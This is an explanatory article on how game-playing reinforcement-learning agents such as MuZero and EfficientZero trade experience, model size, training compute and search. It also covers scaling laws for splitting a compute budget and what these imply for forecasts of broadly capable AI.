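# How game-playing agents scale with compute and experience, and what that implies for AI forecasts

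## Game-playing agents, their budgets and how they are scored

A game-playing agent is a computer program that learns a game by playing it, using the score as feedback. Games suit this research because the score is exact, losing does no harm, and a computer can often run the game much faster than a person could play it. Over the past decade, researchers have built agents that need less and less practice to reach a given level of play. If that continues, broadly capable agents, meaning systems that can do most of the computer-based work people do, may arrive sooner. That depends on what agents need more of in order to practice less, and on whether an agent that learns one game quickly can learn anything else quickly.

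### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program is the agent and the game is its environment. At each turn the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a board position, and picks an action. The game returns a new observation and a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. One action and the game's response make up one environment step, and researchers count experience in these steps. In Atari console games an agent usually picks one action for every four frames, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so 100,000 steps come to about 111 minutes of play.

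The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A move that earns nothing now may win the game later, so most methods also estimate a value: the total future reward the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps to its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a situation *s* under a policy π as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

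Here the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps, 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the current value.

An untrained agent has to learn these values, and the simplest way is by trial alone. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the situation it just left towards the reward it got plus its estimate for the situation it has reached. For example, in a corridor of ten cells with a reward of 1 for walking off the far end, the first walk changes only the last cell's estimate, because no other step led to a reward or to a cell with an estimate above zero. The second walk also changes the ninth cell's estimate. Each walk extends the change back by one cell, so the agent needs ten walks, or 100 steps, before the first cell's estimate is above zero.

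If the agent also has a model, which predicts the situation and reward that follow from an action, then after a single walk it can pick remembered cells at random, look up what came next, and update their values without moving. On average, about 90 of these imagined updates carry the reward back to the first cell, so the agent plays 10 steps instead of 100 and does the remaining updates from memory. Richard Sutton built an algorithm called Dyna on this idea around 1990.

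Real games are harder to predict than a corridor. The agent has to train a network to predict them (a learned model), and errors in the predictions can lead to a worse policy. Learning a model is still attractive because trial-only methods can be, as Murphy puts it, very sample inefficient, meaning that they may need a great many environment steps to find a good policy. Sample efficiency means reaching a given level of play in few steps.

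An agent can use a model either to generate imaginary practice in the background, as Dyna does, or to look ahead before each move. Agents usually look ahead by tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and scores the branches. The term planning agent covers both uses of a model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches using the rules of the game, which are programmed in. Its successor MuZero learns its own model, and EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that other researchers modified to learn from less play.

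An agent with a model still needs to explore, because it can't learn to predict or value what it has never encountered. One crude way to make it explore is to have it act at random on a small fraction of its steps, but this works badly in some games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Freeway, where the player gets no reward until it has crossed a busy road, and random steps rarely add up to a crossing.

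### Four budgets

A developer can use four resources to make an agent more skilled. Experience is the number of environment steps the agent plays while it learns. Model size is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in its network, or the amount of arithmetic the network does for one step. Training compute is all the arithmetic used for learning, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Search during play is the looking ahead that the trained agent does before it moves.

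An agent that uses less of one of these resources often uses more of another. For example, suppose agents A and B become equally good at the same game. Agent A chooses each move with one pass through its network and needs 1,000,000 steps to learn. Agent B searches before every move, which takes 50 passes, but needs only 100,000 steps. A therefore makes 1 million passes during training and B makes 5 million. B is ten times more sample efficient but, measured by passes, five times less compute efficient, meaning that it needs five times as much computation to reach the same level of play. Which agent is preferable depends on how easy it is to obtain steps. A is much better for Atari games, where an emulator runs thousands of steps per second, but B is better if every step ties up a robot or a human tester.

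Agents can also need very different amounts of compute to train on the same amount of experience. Training compute is roughly the product of model size, the number of steps and the number of times the agent goes back over each step, plus any search it runs during training. Lu and colleagues measured how long several agents took to train on 100,000 steps of an Atari game, using one graphics card. DreamerV3, which practises inside a compressed model of the game, took 4 to 4.5 hours. DIAMOND, which generates every predicted screen with a diffusion network of the kind behind AI image generators, took 145 to 150 hours. A chart with environment steps on the horizontal axis would put both agents at the same place along that axis.

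Search during play is the only budget the developer can change after training has ended. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran each trained network for the board game Hex with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Training happens once, but search uses compute on every move of every game, and the amount can grow very fast with depth. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so checking every line four moves deep (two by each side) means examining about 1.5 million positions. AlphaZero examines far fewer because, as Murphy explains, its network limits both the breadth and depth of the tree. The policy selects which branches to explore, and the value estimate replaces playing a branch to the end.

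### The test games

Six games or families of games recur in this research. Atari refers to several dozen console games of the 1970s and 1980s, including Pong and Breakout, which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned into a common test platform. Its low-practice version, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 environment steps on each of 26 games. Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games with program-generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Craftax is a survival game on a grid, with gathering, crafting and dungeons, and it runs fast enough on graphics chips to make a billion steps practical. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because a bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Dota 2 is an online battle game in which two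 teams of five fight in real time for most of an hour, with each team seeing only part of the map. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells.

### What "general-purpose" can mean

The word "general" causes a good deal of confusion here, because people apply it to three different achievements.

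The most modest kind of generality is a general algorithm. The developer trains an agent on Pong, then uses the same program to train a new network from scratch on Breakout. The algorithm can learn both games, but the network trained on Pong can't play Breakout. Most Atari research works this way, including Atari 100k.

A multi-game network plays every game in the collection with a single set of parameters. What it learns in one game may help it in another, but the developer must still supply practice, or recordings of another player's practice, for each game.

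An agent can also learn on the spot, working out the rules of a game it has never seen while playing it. ARC-AGI-3 tests this without telling the agent what counts as winning, so the agent has to discover the aim of the game as well. Learning on the spot can be hard to distinguish from prior training, because an agent that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles may appear to be learning when it is mostly recognising something familiar. For this reason *ARC-AGI-3* keeps systems built or trained specially for its kind of game off the official leaderboard.

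Most jobs look more like learning on the spot than like Atari 100k. A new employee brings a lifetime of other knowledge and doesn't get to practice a task a hundred thousand times. So if networks trained from scratch come to need less practice at Breakout, that is at best indirect evidence about learning on the spot, which is the ability that matters most for a broadly capable agent.

### Scores

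Raw game scores are useless for comparison across games. The reference human gets 30.5 points in Breakout and 69,571 in Private Eye. *The Arcade Learning Environment* considered dividing each agent's score by that of a random player, and found that this breaks down in a game like Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing and a modest score of 10 or 20 turns into thousands. Researchers have settled on two reference points instead of one. The human-normalized score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) defines it, is

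$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

so that random play comes out at 0% and the reference human at 100%. In Breakout random play earns 1.7 points. An agent that earns 16.1 therefore has (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8, or 50%.

Some games leave far more room above 100% than others. Pong ends when one side reaches 21. Random play averages −20.7 there and the human averages 14.6, so a perfect agent gets 118%. In Breakout, a score of 300 is 1,036%. One score that high can raise the mean well above the agent's usual result. Five games at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 1,036% have a mean of 247% and a median of 60%, and only the median gives a fair idea of how the agent usually does. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists both, along with a capped version that counts anything above 100% as 100%.

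The human baseline in the formula is also somewhat questionable. The reference scores come from professional game testers with about two hours of practice on each game, which is roughly what Atari 100k allows the agent. *GDI* (2021) objects that this baseline falls far short of the best human players, so calling an agent superhuman for beating it is misleading. On the other hand, the testers had an advantage over an untrained network because they already knew what balls and ladders were.

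Two-player games need a different yardstick, because a win means little without knowing who lost. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point can be set anywhere. Jones sets it at perfect play in Hex, which he can do because a program exists that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. He notes that Elo has a weakness, which is that it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively all earn the same rating, so the ratings don't predict who wins any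 of their matches.

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it takes to finish a level with the number a good human player needs when playing the game for the first time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are the same if learning efficiency means learning from little experience. But the score doesn't count computation between actions, so an agent can improve its score by using more computation, much as agent B did above.

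### Power laws

The ARC-AGI-3 score for a level is the human's action count divided by the agent's, squared. If the human needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, one that takes 40 gets 6.25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Doubling the actions always cuts the score to a quarter, except where a cap applies to agents that beat the human. The score therefore follows a power law, a relation of the form *y* = *a*·*x*ᵇ, in which multiplying *x* by a given factor always multiplies *y* by a fixed factor. A power law appears as a straight line with slope *b* on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

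ARC-AGI-3's designers chose its exponent, whereas researchers have to fit the exponent in a scaling law to measurements. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from compute, model size or experience. Jones traces the modern interest in these laws to Hestness and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the performance of language models followed a power law in the size of the training dataset. Later teams added model size and then training compute to the formula. The interest is financial, because if the power law still holds at larger scales, researchers can use a series of small, cheap training runs to predict what an expensive one will achieve.

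When the scaling exponent is small, large increases in compute bring only small improvements. If an agent's error falls as compute to the power −0.1, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the error, and halving the error takes 1,024 times the compute. A new method can improve on this in two ways. A constant-factor gain divides the compute needed by the same number at every level of play, which shifts the line of error against compute sideways on a log-log plot. A slope gain changes the exponent. With an exponent of −0.2, halving the error takes 32 times the compute instead of 1,024, and the advantage grows with each further halving.

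Elo ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If an agent gained 200 points with each tenfold increase in compute, its odds against a fixed opponent would grow as the square root of compute, a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

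## How a planning agent learns from little play

MuZero has to learn the model of the game that AlphaZero gets from its programmers. EfficientZero is MuZero with three changes and a much smaller network, so it works mostly for the same reasons MuZero does.

### MuZero's three networks

The first of MuZero's networks, the representation network, compresses the most recent screens into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the reward and the hidden state that should follow. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value. If *o* is the observation, *s* a hidden state and *a* an action, then

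$$s = h(o), \qquad (r, s') = g(s, a), \qquad (p, v) = f(s)$$

For each decision, the agent runs the representation network once, on the real screen. It can then apply the dynamics network repeatedly to simulate any sequence of actions without playing them in the game.

MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and policies, so the model's hidden states don't have to resemble the screen. Many other learned models predict the next screen pixel by pixel, and so use much of their capacity on scenery that never affects the score. MuZero avoids this waste, but its training gives the model very little to learn from, which becomes a serious problem when the agent has little practice.

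### Searching inside the model

The prediction network's policy is a first guess, which tree search improves by running a fixed number of simulations, 50 per move in Atari. Each simulation starts at the current situation and follows actions down the tree until it reaches one that no earlier simulation has tried. It then calls the dynamics network once to get the new hidden state and the prediction network once to estimate that state's value. It adds this value, along with any rewards predicted on the way, to the running average of every action on the path.

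At each fork the simulation takes the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the action's average value so far, *P* is the probability the prediction network gave it, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times simulations have taken it, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all actions in state *s*. The constants are usually 1.25 and 19,652. *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the agent, notes that with around 100 simulations the logarithm is so close to zero that it hardly matters.

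Suppose the search must choose between left and right, and of 20 earlier simulations from this position, 16 went left and 4 went right. Left has an average value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.7, while right has 0.5 and 0.3. Adding each move's bonus to its average value gives 0.600 + 0.230 = 0.830 for left and 0.500 + 0.335 = 0.835 for right, so the next simulation goes right, even though left has the higher average. If that visit leaves right's average unchanged, its bonus drops to 0.286 and the following simulation goes left again. The search therefore tries promising moves most often but keeps checking the others.

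### Training on what the search finds

After 50 simulations, the agent counts how many began with each move. If 40 began with left and 10 with right, the search's policy is 80% left and 20% right, compared with the network's original guess of 70% and 30%. The agent picks its real move from the search's policy. It then stores the screen, the move, the reward and the visit counts.

To train the networks, the program picks a stored position, feeds the screen to the representation network, and runs the dynamics network through the moves that the agent actually made next, usually five of them. Along the way it compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and the predicted policies with the search's visit shares. It compares each predicted value with a target:

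$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

The *u*'s are the next *k* real rewards, and *v* is the network's estimate of the situation's value after them. For example, with *k* = 5 and a discount factor of 0.988, if the next five rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and the estimate at the end is 10, the target is 0.98 + 9.41, or about 10.4. The program then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors.

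Training teaches the prediction network to immediately give the answer that the search needed 50 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better guess and improves it further. According to *Remaking EfficientZero*, this works well enough that MuZero can outperform AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules of the game.

### Reanalysis

Only part of the agent's stored play goes out of date. The screens, moves and rewards stay correct because they are facts about the game. The visit counts and value estimates come from the network the agent had at the time, which was poor early in training. If the program keeps using them as targets, it trains the current network to imitate an older one.

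Reanalysis fixes this by running a fresh search from a stored screen with the current network. The new visit counts and values replace the old ones as training targets. The agent can do this for the same screen hundreds of times as its network improves, without using any environment steps. Each search takes as much computation as choosing a move in the game, so reanalysis improves sample efficiency by using more training compute. The developer controls how much by setting the share of training targets that come from fresh searches.

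Even with reanalysis, MuZero did worse on Atari 100k than SPR, the best earlier agent, which chooses its moves without search. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran their own implementation of MuZero with reanalysis and got a mean human-normalized score of 56.2% and a median of 22.7%, compared with 70.4% and 41.5% for SPR. At that point, it was reasonable to doubt whether planning helped when an agent sees only images and gets little practice.

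### EfficientZero's three changes

Ye and colleagues traced MuZero's trouble to three causes and made one change to address each. They then ran ablations, removing one change at a time and retraining the agent on all 26 games.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| Without matching of predicted and observed states | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without prediction of summed rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
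| Without corrected value targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero, same settings | 56.2% | 22.7% |

The change with the largest effect gives the dynamics network more to learn from. In most games, the large majority of steps bring no reward, so MuZero's model learns little from them. But every stored step also includes the next screen. EfficientZero runs that screen through the representation network and trains the dynamics network to predict the resulting hidden state. That state contains 2,304 numbers, so the model can learn a lot even from a step without reward. This training is self-supervised because the target comes from the observations.

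An agent can make predicted and observed states match by turning every screen into the same state. EfficientZero avoids this with SimSiam, a technique from image recognition that adjusts the predicted state while holding the observed state fixed. Without this change, the Pong score fell from 20.6, nearly perfect, to −1.5. Ye and colleagues also trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the agent's hidden states. This network could roughly redraw screens from states predicted several steps ahead when the agent was trained with the change, but only the current screen when it wasn't. This suggests that without the change, the predictions had drifted into something the other networks couldn't use.

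EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the steps so far, instead of the reward for each step. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, they will obviously lose a point, but it's hard to tell on which step. MuZero has to predict each step's reward separately, and the errors add up over a long search. EfficientZero predicts the total using a network with a memory that processes the predicted states in order. To test this, Ye and colleagues collected 100,000 steps with a half-trained Pong agent and trained both kinds of predictor on part of them. The step-by-step predictor fitted its training data better, but the predictor of totals had a much smaller error on data not used for training. In Crazy Climber, however, the agent scored higher without the change (106,090) than with it (80,125).

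The third change corrects the value targets. Reanalysis can replace the estimate at the end of the formula for *z*, but the real rewards before it still come from moves that an older, weaker policy chose. If the old agent blundered two steps after a position, the blunder lowers that position's target even if the current agent would play it well. EfficientZero therefore uses five real rewards for the newest play and one fewer for each 30,000 training updates of age, down to a minimum of one. For a step played 70,000 updates ago, the target includes three real rewards. EfficientZero then runs a fresh search from the point where those rewards end and uses the resulting value. In the game Up N Down, this correction cut the average error of the targets from 0.657 to 0.569 for play from early in training, and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the most recent play.

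The fresh search for the value roughly doubles the compute needed for reanalysis, and it may be the less useful half of the correction. Ye and colleagues tested the two halves separately on eight games. Using the full five rewards regardless of age cut the score by about half in Asterix, Qbert and Up N Down. Leaving out the fresh search barely changed the scores in those three games, but it lowered the scores in Pong and Seaquest.

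### The result, and how firm it is

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference on Atari 100k in both mean and median. It trains a separate network for each of the 26 games. Training on one game's two hours of play takes 7 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). Ye and colleagues compare this with a MuZero agent that takes 12 hours to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. That comparison doesn't measure compute efficiency, though, because the chips differ and the agents don't reach the same level of play.

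The published scores for *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* depend on the version. The first arXiv version gives a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%. The abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, gives 194.3% and 109.0%. The NeurIPS figures match the supplement, which averages three training runs per game. Scores can differ a lot between runs. In Asterix, the three scores were 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031.

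EfficientZero's results are also uneven across games. In the first version, it beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. Its score of 406.5 in Breakout is about 1,406% of the human level, and without that game the mean would fall from 190% to about 142%. The agent reached 2% of the human level in Seaquest and 0.1% in Private Eye.

DQN, an earlier DeepMind agent that learned only by trial and error, had a mean score of 220% and a median of 96% on these games after 200 million frames. EfficientZero reached roughly the same level after 400,000 frames, or 1/500 as much play.

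### How much practice happens in the model

That factor of 500 includes only real play. The settings in the supplement allow an estimate of how much imagined play accompanies it.

Each training update uses a batch of 256 stored sequences, and the training loss covers five positions in each, which makes 1,280 positions. The program runs a fresh search for the policy at 99% of them and another for the value at all of them. That is about 2,550 searches per update. Each search has 50 simulations, and each simulation takes one imagined step, meaning one call to the dynamics network and one to the prediction network:

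$$256 \times 5 \times (0.99 + 1) \times 50 \approx 127{,}000 \text{ imagined steps per update}$$

The agent makes 120,000 updates over 100,000 environment steps, or 1.2 per step. At that rate, it takes about 153,000 imagined steps for each real one. Choosing the real move adds only 50 more, and running the dynamics network through the stored sequences adds about 1,500. The first arXiv version of the paper lists 220,000 updates, which would raise the 153,000 to around 280,000.

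The agent takes 153,000 imagined steps for every real step, or about 15 billion over a whole training run. Playing that many steps at the game's normal speed of 15 per second would take 32 years. The four GPUs compute them in 7 hours, at roughly 600,000 per second.

### Is that really little experience?

Some people have objected that the sample efficiency of an agent like this isn't impressive, because it does nearly all its practice "in its head". Suppose someone plays chess against a computer for 15 minutes, until they know the rules, and then plays against themselves in their mind for 8,000 years. They might become a brilliant player, and it would be true that they had needed only 15 minutes of real chess, but that would be an odd way to describe how they learned.

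The count supports this objection, although the chess story is exaggerated. The ratio of 8,000 years to 15 minutes is about 280 million to one, compared with EfficientZero's 153,000 to one. At EfficientZero's ratio, the chess player would sit in the chair for a little over four years. Each search also starts from a screen the agent really saw and looks some way past it, so most of the 15 billion imagined steps explore short alternatives to moves it made, rather than whole games. Even so, they outnumber DQN's 50 million real steps by about 300 to one. If imagined steps count as experience, EfficientZero needs far more of it than DQN, rather than 500 times less.

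If the goal is to win and real steps are the main constraint, it seems right to count a machine's ability to replace real practice with imagined practice as an advantage, even though people can't do the same. But for judging whether the agent learns as a person does, or how much computation a harder task would take, the 15 billion steps are at least as informative as the 100,000.

The chess story is also inaccurate because the player gets all their real experience first, whereas EfficientZero alternates between real and imagined play. During the first 100,000 updates, it takes about one real step per update, and every 100 updates the program copies the latest network into the agent that plays the game. Only the last 20,000 updates happen without new real play. Alternating matters because imagined play can't supply facts that the model lacks. If nobody castled in the first 15 minutes, the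 chess player could think for 8,000 years without discovering castling. An agent that keeps returning to the real game has a chance to encounter what its model has missed and correct the model.

Experiments on other kinds of agent provide some evidence that returning to the game matters. Lu and colleagues trained five agents that practise inside learned models, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND. They froze each finished model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game of Pong. The agent STORM had scored 18.7, but the new policy trained in its model scored −21, the lowest possible score. For DIAMOND, the score fell from 19.7 to −9.6. They ran the same test on all 26 games for four of the agents, and each agent's new policies did worse in at least 22 games.

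Strong agents can evidently have weak models. When Lu and colleagues let an unrelated Pong player act inside the agents' frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason, although the sequences produced by the agents' own policies had looked fine. They suggest that such a model is accurate mainly near the agent's current way of playing, and that new play keeps correcting it as the agent changes. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies keep learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so the explanation must be incomplete.

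These results come from one training run per agent, and none of the five agents belongs to the MuZero family. EfficientZero may depend less on its model staying accurate over long stretches, because its searches always start from real screens. But if its model is similar to those of the five agents, 8,000 years of play simulated entirely inside it would be mostly wasted.

A last reply to the objection is that people may rehearse too. Tetris players see falling blocks in their dreams, solutions come to mind after a night's sleep, and the brain replays recent experience during rest. Nobody can count how many games a person plays this way, so it may be unfair to count the machine's. This makes the comparison less certain, but rehearsal can't account for a difference this large. Someone who rehearsed day and night at 20 times the speed of the game would need about a year and a half to get through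 32 years of play, and the human testers had two hours. The testers could, however, draw on their knowledge of the world, whereas EfficientZero's networks start from random numbers. The two-hour figure therefore leaves out a great deal of learning on both sides and is a poor basis for saying which learns faster.

### A small network and faster training

EfficientZero's tiny network makes all this imagined play practical. Its dynamics network has one residual block, the repeating unit of a common type of image network, while MuZero's has 16. Ye and colleagues found that the smaller network performed no worse when data was limited.

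There are a few likely reasons. The network has to handle one game and trains on only 100,000 steps of play, which may not be enough to train a larger network well. It also doesn't have to play well on its own, because the search can correct a rough first guess. The published ablations vary the training method, not the network's size, so they don't show which of these reasons matter. None of them would apply to a network that had to cover many games or a more complicated world. A larger network would also make each of the 15 billion imagined steps take more compute.

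*SpeedyZero*, a later version of EfficientZero that spreads training over many processors, cuts training time by a factor of 14.5 with about the same sample efficiency. It reaches human-level scores on the Atari benchmark in 35 minutes, using 300,000 steps of play. Splitting the work this way requires much larger batches, which tend to make training unstable, and two of its new techniques are meant to prevent this. Shorter training time doesn't by itself mean better compute efficiency, because many processors working for half an hour can do as much arithmetic as a few working all day.

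EfficientZero V2, from 2024, extended the method to a wider range of tasks. The original search needs a short list of possible actions, which suits a joystick but not a robot arm whose joints can move by any amount. For simulated robot tasks, Ye and colleagues divided each direction of movement into five settings. They kept to simple tasks because the number of combinations grows quickly, and six joints with five settings each give 15,625 possible actions. EfficientZero V2 instead samples possible movements and searches among those.

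## Dividing a compute budget between model size and experience

EfficientZero learns from little practice, but it doesn't necessarily use compute well. A developer with a fixed amount of compute could train a larger network or let a smaller one play for longer. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate the best split before paying for the training run. Most of the measurements so far come from agents that don't plan, so the known laws describe simpler agents than EfficientZero.

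### Why the average score is a poor yardstick

A scaling law needs a measure of performance that changes smoothly as compute grows. For language models, this is the error in predicting the next word. Game agents usually have only an average score, which depends on how the game's designer chose to award points.

In StarPilot, a Procgen space shooter, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 if it survives to the end of the level. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) points out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. The score can therefore climb slowly and then jump while the agent improves at a steady rate. A line fitted to the slow part would badly underestimate later scores. Human-normalized scores have the same problem, because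 they only shift and stretch the original scale.

### Measuring performance in compute

Hilton and colleagues measured an agent's performance by the compute needed to reach its score, rather than by the score itself. They trained networks of several sizes in the same way and recorded how much compute each used to reach a given score. The smallest of these amounts is the intrinsic performance of any agent with that score. Suppose a small network averages 10 points in StarPilot after 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a medium one after 3 × 10¹⁴ and a large one after 5 × 10¹⁴. Any agent that averages 10 points then has an intrinsic performance of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If reaching 15 points takes only slightly more compute, an agent that jumps from 10 points to 15 improves only slightly in intrinsic performance.

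Intrinsic performance is a somewhat circular measure. For the best network at each budget, it equals compute by definition, so a developer can't use it to predict what score a larger budget will bring. But it does show how much performance a network of the wrong size loses, which is enough to find the right size.

Once they left out the earliest part of training, Hilton and colleagues found that one formula fitted all their games:

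$$I^{-\beta} = A\,N^{-\alpha_N} + B\,E^{-\alpha_E}$$

Here *I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the number of environment steps. The other letters are positive constants that differ from game to game. The left side behaves like an error, since it shrinks as performance improves. The first term on the right is the error from having too small a network, and the second is the error from too little experience.

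With unlimited experience, the second term vanishes but the first remains, so a small network eventually stops improving. An unlimited network would still need experience. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated their StarPilot curve to an infinitely wide network and found that it would need about half as many steps as their largest real network to reach the same level. Making the network even bigger could therefore save at most about half the steps in that game.

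### The best size for a budget

If running the game costs nothing, training compute is proportional to *N* × *E*, and doubling the network means halving the experience. Growing the network by 1% cuts the first term by about α_N percent of its value. Playing 1% fewer steps raises the second term by about α_E percent of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

$$\alpha_N\,A\,N^{-\alpha_N} = \alpha_E\,B\,E^{-\alpha_E}$$

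The two terms have to keep this ratio as the compute budget *C* grows, which gives the rule for the best model size:

$$N \propto C^{\,1/(1+\alpha_N/\alpha_E)}$$

If α_N and α_E are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and the network and the experience should grow at the same rate. If α_E is twice α_N, the exponent is 0.67. With ten times the compute, the network should then be 4.6 times larger and the amount of experience only 2.2 times larger, because error falls more slowly with network size than with experience.

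A small mistake in the split wastes little compute. If α_N and α_E are both 0.5, and a developer makes the network twice as large as it should be and so halves the experience, the result is as good as a well-divided run with 79% of the compute. If the network is ten times too large, the result is only as good as a well-divided run with 11% of the compute.

Hilton and colleagues fitted the formula in three settings. They trained agents on three Procgen games for 200 million steps each, with networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size. They also trained agents on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 for between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion steps, and on a toy task built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the toy task, the agent sees a digit at each step and gets a reward for naming it correctly.

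| Setting | Exponent for the best model size | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute | Growth in experience for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | about 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times | 4.0 to 2.2 times |
| Dota 2, one against one | about 0.76 | 5.8 times | 1.7 times |
| MNIST toy task | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times | 2.2 to 1.6 times |

They warn against taking these exponents literally. The best learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) depends on the length of the run, so a careful study would train a separate agent for each budget. To save money, they instead trained each network in one long run and measured it at different points. Some of the larger MNIST networks also stopped training before their size gave them an advantage.

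In work on language models, estimates of the exponent relating optimal model size to compute have varied with the method used. Kaplan and colleagues got about 0.73 in 2020, using a method closer to that of Hilton and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the exponent more carefully in 2022 and got about 0.50. Hilton and colleagues say careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but call their own results inconclusive on this.

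They are more confident that the right amount of experience for a network of a given size differs enormously between games. To be compute-optimal, a network of the same size needs around 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on the simplest version of the MNIST task. They think the main reason is that the results of actions take longer to appear in Dota 2. Except on the MNIST task, the best network for a given compute budget was also consistently smaller than the best generative model (the kind that produces text or images) for the same budget, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

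### Paying for the game as well

The rule changes if the game itself is expensive to run. Hilton and colleagues let *N*ₑ stand for the size of a network that would cost as much per step as the game does. The total cost is then proportional to (*N* + *N*ₑ) × *E*, and the best split satisfies

$$\left(1+\frac{N_e}{N}\right)\alpha_N\,A\,N^{-\alpha_N} = \alpha_E\,B\,E^{-\alpha_E}$$

Suppose one step of the game takes as much compute as running a network of 100,000 parameters. Moving from a network of 10,000 parameters to one of 100,000 raises the compute per step from 110,000 to 200,000 units, so a network ten times larger uses only 1.8 times the compute. The next tenfold increase in size multiplies the compute per step by 5.5. Using a network that takes much less compute than the game is therefore wasteful, except on very small budgets. Once the network takes far more compute than the game,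 the extra factor is close to 1 and the original rule applies again.

Counting the resources used by both the game and the agent is a middle ground between sample efficiency, which in effect counts only the game's, and compute efficiency, which usually counts only the agent's. It assumes that the developer can measure both in the same unit and add them up.

### Testing the predictions on larger runs

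*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) avoids some of these weaknesses. The team tuned the training settings first, trained separate agents for each budget, and checked their scaling laws on runs 10 and 100 times larger than those used to fit them. The agents used A2C, a simple algorithm without planning, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates values. They played StarPilot from screen images and Craftax from a symbolic description of the map and the player's inventory.

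In the first of two stages, Zheng and colleagues looked for the best learning rate and batch size (the number of steps used for each update). Without this stage, a large network might look worse than a small one only because its settings were wrong. For each budget, they tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four network sizes. They fitted power laws to the results up to 10¹⁶ FLOP and used them to predict the best settings at 10¹⁷. Agents with the predicted settings averaged 32.02 points in StarPilot and 63.46 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.76 for the best settings found.

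In the second stage, they split budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP between model size and number of steps in different ways. They measured model size as *M*, the FLOP spent on each step during training, so total compute is *M* times the number of steps. At each budget, networks of intermediate size did best. They fitted a curve through the ten repeated runs at each size and took its peak as the best size. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes for budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gave an exponent of 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax.

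With an exponent of 0.44, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a model 10^0.44 = 2.75 times larger and 10^0.56 = 3.6 times more experience. A hundredfold increase corresponds to a model 7.6 times larger and 13 times more experience. The exponents for both games are slightly below 0.5, roughly as the conjecture of a common value would predict, but two games and one algorithm are weak support for it.

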